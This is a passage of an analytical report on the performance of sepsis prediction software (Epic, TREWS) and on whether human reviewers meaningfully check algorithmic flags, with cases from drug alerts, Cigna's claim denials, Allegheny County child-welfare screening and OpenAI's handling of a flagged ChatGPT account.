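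That result may overstate the benefit. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 cases a year and 20 of those patients die. If an alert leads it to diagnose 50 milder cases as well, one of whom dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alert has saved nobody. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the model.

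### The second version

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that Epic began developing a new model in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new model replaced the original model's definition of sepsis with Sepsis-3, which requires worsening organ function around the time of a suspected infection. Michigan researchers had criticised Epic's reliance on billing codes, but Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that they thought Epic's original analysis used a different definition and was not wrong. Hospitals can tune the new model on their own patients' records.

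The tuning addresses a weakness. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of the new version. It covers 227,091 patient visits and stays in four health systems, all of which had tuned the new version. For each health system, the researchers found the cutoff that would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

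| Health system | Cutoff for 60% sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC before sepsis | AUC before clinicians suspected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 37 | 25% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 35 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and it lost little accuracy when the researchers excluded scores calculated after clinicians began to suspect sepsis. This is good evidence that Epic largely fixed the worst problem with the first version.

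The score is not a probability, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. A hospital also cannot simply copy another's cutoff, because the same cutoff can catch a different share of cases at each hospital. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating the new version. At 25, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, while the other three health systems would catch more.

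The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis before then. They made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as misses, sensitivity there falls to 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%. Some of these patients may have been so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

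Live alerts can also make their own predictions come true. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics, and an alert encourages them to do both. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the four systems switched models, but this is only some reassurance because all four had already been using alerts from the old version. The definition also omits patients with sepsis that staff never treated, much as the early PSA studies omitted cancers in men who never had a biopsy.

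Silent tests, in which the software calculates scores but staff do not see them, avoid the first of these problems. Dutta and colleagues ran one across nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in 2024, covering 198,494 patient visits and stays. At a cutoff of 9, the tuned model caught 82% of the cases that met the Sepsis-3 definition. It flagged 21% of all visits and stays, and 11% of those flags were correct.

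The new model caught 82% of sepsis cases in Boston, while the old one caught 33% in Michigan. To a nurse, its alerts would still seem no better than those of the old model, which flagged 18% of hospitalisations and was right 12% of the time. Sepsis was less than half as common in the Boston data, at 2.9%, so a model had to be much better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it to achieve the same positive predictive value. The comparison is approximate because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Among the same Boston patients, the number with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used.

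They also repeated Kamran's test and concluded that the new version did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. Their results for blood cultures and antibiotics support this. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, although a separate measure of precision improved. Some of the new version's accuracy may still depend on what doctors have already ordered.

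A single patient can also trigger many alerts, which most evaluations ignore. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, silently tested an untuned copy of the new version on 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals. When they judged the model by each patient's highest score, its AUC was 0.86, and a cutoff of 25 gave a positive predictive value of 14.5%, or six false alerts for each true one. They then checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, which is closer to what a nurse would experience over a shift.

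Hospitals often mute repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often have false alerts first, and the mute can then block a true alert. In the four health systems, the same rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues found that it did not make the remaining ones accurate. A hospital might do better to allow a new alert if the score has risen sharply since the last one.

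In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the improved version for live predictions, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A review of outside tests published up to that month found an average AUC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic told TechTarget that most of the studies in the review covered its first-generation models. That is a fair defence of the new version, but the finding is still relevant to hospitals that use the original.

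### TREWS and the patients whose alerts got a quick answer

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has better reported results. After feedback from clinicians, its designers made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sounding an alert, which reduces false alarms but shortens the warning time. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters (about 7%) at five hospitals and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff recorded evaluations of 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

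The 38% is not directly comparable with the positive predictive values for Epic's model, because the clinicians who judged whether an alert was right had just seen it and may have been influenced by it. The response rate is still impressive. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

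The best-known result for TREWS is that patients with sepsis were less likely to die in hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Researchers followed 590,736 patients at the five hospitals and based this finding on the 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before they received antibiotics. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* presents the difference as an effect of the software, and the 2026 commentary calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality.

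But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. They adjusted for how patients presented and how ill they were, but could not adjust for everything that makes a clinician respond quickly. For example, a ward with enough nurses may respond to alerts sooner and also give better care in other ways.

Suppose 500 patients with sepsis are on well-staffed wards, where 12% die, and 500 are on overstretched wards, where 18% die. Staff confirm 80% of alerts within three hours on the first kind of ward and 40% on the second. Suppose also that a quick confirmation makes no difference to anyone's survival. The death rates would still be

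- quick confirmation: (400 × 0.12 + 200 × 0.18) / 600 = 14%
- slow or no confirmation: (100 × 0.12 + 300 × 0.18) / 400 = 16.5%

The first rate is 15% lower than the second, close to the reported difference, even though faster responses prevented no deaths in this example. Bias could also run the other way if clinicians responded fastest to the patients who looked most likely to die. The real study may have found a true benefit, and earlier treatment could plausibly produce one, but the study's design cannot separate that benefit from differences in staffing or in how obvious each case was.

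The comparison also cannot measure the effect of having TREWS, because every patient in it had an alert. To do so, researchers could randomly assign wards or hospitals to live or silent alerts and compare deaths among all their patients. Including patients without a sepsis diagnosis would prevent extra diagnoses of mild cases from artificially lowering the death rate.

Restricting the study to alerts that came before antibiotics strengthened it, because doctors' prescriptions could not have triggered those alerts, though some of the doctors may still have suspected sepsis and ordered tests. Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS, calls it the first AI-based device cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification*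 (2026) dates the clearance to 30 April 2026. The clearance means the agency found the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and it does not require proof that the alerts save lives. Under its terms, clinicians must not rely on TREWS alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis.

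## What reviewers do with flagged cases

The FDA's rule that clinicians must not rely on TREWS alone protects patients only if clinicians notice when the software is wrong. Critics of such arrangements say people tend to approve whatever the software produces. Four review processes are documented well enough to check this claim: doctors' responses to drug warnings, a health insurer's batch denials, a county's child-welfare hotline, and OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account.

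### How to recognise a rubber stamp

Suppose software flags 1,000 cases and is right about 900 of them. Three reviewers then check the flags.

| Reviewer | Correct flags upheld | Mistaken flags upheld | Agreement with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every mistake | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Rejects one flag in ten at random | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Approves everything | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 100% |

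The first two reviewers agree with the software equally often, although one is perfect and the other is useless. If the software had been right every time, a perfect reviewer would have agreed with all of it. A high agreement rate therefore proves nothing by itself. A better measure is

share of mistaken flags overturned − share of correct flags overturned

which is 1 for the first reviewer and 0 for the other two. To calculate it, someone has to find out independently which flags were mistaken. METR's review of Anthropic's February report supplied a little evidence of this kind, since it found a miscounted survey answer.

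Time per case is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because a quick decision can be correct if the case is simple. But a reviewer who spends less time on a case than it takes to open the file cannot have used its contents.

### Drug warnings

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may interact with another drug, duplicate one or conflict with an allergy. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. The default here is to keep the original prescription, so rubber-stamping would mean overriding warnings without considering them.

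Doctors dismiss most of the drug warnings their software gives them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug interactions. It cites early studies with override rates of 58% to 95% and recent ones with rates of 91% to 96%, so twenty years of work on these systems has not made doctors noticeably more receptive. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff in two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million warnings. The software there produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs prescribed to inpatients.

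These rates would be fine if nearly all the warnings were irrelevant. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* checked this in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already filtered out many unimportant warnings. Over three years, clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of these 496 appropriate. Of the other 158, 34 put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 risked damage to the heart.

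A third of the sampled overrides were therefore mistakes, which sounds like a failed review. But the figure doesn't show how well the clinicians distinguished good warnings from bad ones, because it leaves out the warnings they accepted. If the 32% applied to all of the roughly 14,900 overrides, clinicians would have wrongly dismissed about 4,750 warnings. Suppose every one of the 9,940 warnings they accepted was justified. They would then have heeded

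9,940 / (9,940 + 4,750) ≈ 68%

of the justified warnings and dismissed all the unjustified ones, which is a useful review. If only 32% of the accepted warnings were justified, the same as among those they overrode, they might as well have tossed a coin. The published numbers fit both possibilities. The sample also came from the clinicians who overrode most, who may have been less careful than their colleagues.

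The 40% acceptance rate suggests that filtering helps, since most hospitals report far lower rates. But the studies covered different kinds of warnings, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for why clinicians stop paying attention to alerts. They may be overloaded by too much work or too many uninformative alerts, or they may become desensitised to an alert they have seen many times. Clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more, particularly when many were repeats for the same patient. The amount of work made no clear difference, and clinicians did not gradually lose interest in a newly introduced alert. Ignoring a repeat can be sensible if the doctor has already considered it, but it is risky because the warning may become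 relevant when the patient's condition changes.

The timing of an alert also affects how people respond to it. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. The Epic sepsis alerts in Houston also appeared when staff opened a chart.

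### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, rejected certain claims. Its software compared the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on an approved list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Cigna calls the process PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". According to internal documents, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to process a batch of 50.

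Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but another figure in the documents gives a limit that doesn't depend on it. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, she would have had

(40 × 8 × 3,600) / 121,000 ≈ 9.5 seconds per claim.

That might be enough time to compare two codes with a policy, but it is not enough to open and read a patient's records. Former employees said the doctors never saw those records.

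The process also changed which claims were worth rejecting. An ordinary denial could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars in staff time, so it often paid small bills without reviewing them. Suppose a review costs $300, the bill is $350 and the review always stops an unjustified payment. The insurer should then review a claim only if it is at least 86% likely to be unjustified, by the formula c/(rL). Once a denial costs a few cents, almost any suspicion is enough to justify one. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. This calculation leaves out the cost to patients whose treatment was justified.

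Cigna replied that the reporting was full of errors. It said PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, the software automatically paid 94% of the claims, and doctors could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It added that patients had already received the treatment, and that those who saw in-network doctors should not get a bill. Cigna also said the process involved no algorithms, although a rule that matches codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

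Some of this is a good defence of the software. If 300,000 denials were 6% of the total, the system would have paid about 4.7 million claims in the same two months without delay. But the 94% figure doesn't measure how well doctors reviewed claims, because they saw only the remaining 6%.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case, Cigna says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It says they could do this quickly because the policy already reflected the medical evidence. If the policy is enough to decide a case, a few seconds of review may be enough too, but the doctor's signature then adds very little.

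Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, even though the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though documenting one would normally have required a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and appeals would give a poor estimate because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. At that rate, 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would not be reconsidered unless someone resubmitted the claim.

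Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised a decision by a medical director, which Cigna read as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plans. He let claims for breach of duty and unfair competition go ahead but dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the surviving claims because Cigna had shown that their denials did not come from PxDx.

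At that stage the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' account was true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 about whether the case can cover other patients, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. Cigna had already produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The most useful evidence in them would be how often its doctors refused to sign a denial, and a sample of cases to check whether they refused the right ones. Neither side has published the refusal rate, but the published figures show very fast reviews on a huge scale, which is strong evidence of a rubber stamp.

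### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

The best evidence that reviewers don't just rubber-stamp flagged cases comes from a software fault. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help call staff decide whether to "screen in" a report of possible child abuse or neglect, which means sending a social worker to the family. The tool uses records of earlier welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health to predict whether the authorities will later remove each child from home and whether someone will call about the child again. It converts each prediction to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score for any child in the call.

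If any child's score for removal from home is 18 or more, the software labels the call a mandatory screen-in, but staff can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves. Removal is a proxy for harm, and it partly reflects how the authorities tend to act. A family with several children has more chances to cross the cutoff, because one high score is enough.

The county later discovered that the software had been calculating some scores incorrectly. Its database queries sometimes returned zero for things like past welfare cases, although the records existed. Most scores were still right or nearly right. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, excluding calls the law required the county to investigate.

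Staff paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after they started using it, but chose different ones. For calls whose correct removal score was at least 18, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff did not always follow the software's "mandatory" label, even though rejecting it required a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of the calls with the label, and 57% of those that had it only because of a fault. They were therefore more likely to reject a mistaken label than a correct one.

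Staff were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

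This is much stronger evidence than an override rate, because staff disagreed more often when the score was wrong. Even so, 57% of the wrongly labelled calls were investigated, compared with 45% of calls in general. Some of those investigations may have been justified, since a call with a correct score of 17 is hardly low-risk. But De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that staff corrected scores that were too high, except at the very top of the range. The review therefore protected families with inflated scores less than it protected children whose scores were too low.

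The recalculated scores could also exaggerate how well staff did. Some records changed as cases developed, for example when investigators identified a different person as the abuser, so a recalculated score may reflect information that nobody had at the time of the call. The researchers thought these changes affected the scores less than the database fault did.

The fault was also relatively easy to catch. Staff could look up the correct history in the county's own system and hear details on the phone that the software lacked. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, reportedly never opened the patient's file. The county's staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers wondered whether staff who had only ever worked with a score would do as well.

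### The ChatGPT account

Owen and Hayes (2026) write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations several times in June 2025. Staff then banned the account and debated calling the police, so they clearly did more than confirm a default decision. If there was a failure, it came when managers applied a second, higher threshold for telling the police.

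Who made that decision is disputed. *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a column for a Korean news site, reports that the victims' lawyers say the safety team recommended telling the police and management chose only to ban the account. OpenAI denies that a particular executive took part in the decision. If the lawyers are right, the first reviewers spotted the danger, and someone with more authority overruled them. A high rate of agreement between managers and the written standard would not have revealed the overruling.

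OpenAI appears to have changed the standard before the attack became public. O'Leary's letter of 26 February 2026 dates the work on new criteria to "several months" earlier, and the attack happened on 10 February. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary says this account would meet the new criteria, but she does not mention reviewing other old cases under them. A company that lowers a cutoff because it was missing dangerous people could go back to the cases that staff had recently judged to be just below the old one. There should be relatively few of them, and someone has already read each one.

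In the letter, OpenAI also promised to check the cutoffs in its automated systems regularly, improve how it finds banned users who return, and give the Canadian police a direct contact. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures in response to Canada school shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian ministers had threatened legislation that week if the company did not act quickly. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit filed in September that promised reforms never came. The province wants OpenAI to pay for public costs of the attack and a court to order changes in how the company handles violent conversations.

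OpenAI has also announced measures that require less certainty than a police referral. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes a plan for ChatGPT to be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. A mistake would give an innocent user a less detailed answer, while a mistaken referral might send police to their home. A lower cutoff is therefore reasonable, though more cautious answers would not have replaced a referral in this case.

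정, the lawyer who wrote the column, points out that a case falling short of a company's own standard does not settle whether the law required a report. He also sees an awkward incentive, because a company that looks for dangerous conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks. He suggests that companies decide in advance who judges such cases and on what grounds, and keep a record of each decision that nobody can alter. Outsiders could use these records to check whether the reviews were real.

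### Automation bias and rare targets

Automation bias is psychologists' term for following a machine despite evidence that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which someone acts on a mistaken flag.

In a laboratory experiment for *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those without the aid did better. Those with it missed events it didn't alert them to, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

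A laboratory volunteer has less at stake than a doctor or a social worker, and professionals do not always behave this way. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on automation, while accountability to others for their decisions reduced it. Cigna's doctors had a monthly scorecard of how many cases they cleared, which creates time pressure. In Allegheny County, anyone who overrode a mandatory label had to explain the decision to a supervisor.

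People also make the opposite mistake and ignore useful software after seeing it fail. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosing a fault, and distrust in tasks that involve predicting what people will do. The hotline staff were making predictions, so doctors checking a diagnosis or engineers checking a security alert may not be as willing to disagree with the software.

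Even an attentive reviewer tends to overlook things that rarely appear. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

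This lowers r, the share of harm that a review prevents, for a trigger with many false alarms. If a reviewer misses 30% of the real cases instead of 7%, r falls from at most 0.93 to at most 0.70, and the cutoff c/(rL) rises by a third. If a company lowers its cutoff to catch more cases, each review may therefore prevent less harm than the company planned for. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because reading a case file is quite different from searching an image.

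The same effect applies to reviewers who look for the software's mistakes. As the software improves, its mistakes become rarer and reviewers miss a larger share of them. If Wolfe's figures held, software that was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases would leave 16 uncaught mistakes, while software that was wrong in 10 would leave 3. The reviewer would be less useful with the better software, but the people affected would be better off.

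### Human oversight as cover

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He adds that the policies can make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight gives a government a reason to adopt faulty or controversial software, and lets both the agency and the software's maker blame its mistakes on the person who approved them.

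Oversight can do harm when it leads an agency to accept worse software than it would use without a reviewer. Suppose a county would accept fully automatic software only if it wrongly rejected no more than 2% of applications. Because a person will check the results, the county buys a program that wrongly rejects 10%. The reviewer then has to catch 80% of the mistakes to bring the rate back to 2%. If the reviewer catches only 5% of them, the rate is still 9.5%, and the applicants would have been much better off if the county had not been allowed to rely on a reviewer. But if the county would have bought the same software anyway, even that reviewer helps a little.

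Cigna's process fits Green's description well, although Cigna is a private company. Its health plans promised a doctor's judgement, and doctors' signatures made automatic denials look like the result of that judgement. The California judge refused to accept a button press as a decision, which shows that courts can limit this use of signatures, at least where a contract or statute specifies who must decide.

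The Allegheny results are the best evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that software should help people find its mistakes and let them override it. They warn against full automation because technical faults are always possible. Their evidence comes from one county and one fault, so it shows that useful oversight is possible but gives little indication of how common it is. Green, who does not propose full automation either, would require an agency to show that its planned form of oversight works, and submit that evidence to public review, before it uses the software. This requirement is reasonable, but Allegheny County could not have met it in 2016, because the evidence exists only as a result of an unintended fault.

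Organisations can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting some among the flags and counting how many the reviewers overturn. The test needs few cases. If reviewers approve all of 50 planted mistakes, their true catch rate for such mistakes is at most about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. An insurer could run this test every month with invented claims. A child-welfare agency could use invented calls in training, but showing staff wrong scores for real families would be unethical, as De-Arteaga and colleagues note. To learn how staff behave with real families, the agency has to study accidental scoring faults, and outsiders can study these only if the agency admits to them, as Allegheny County did.
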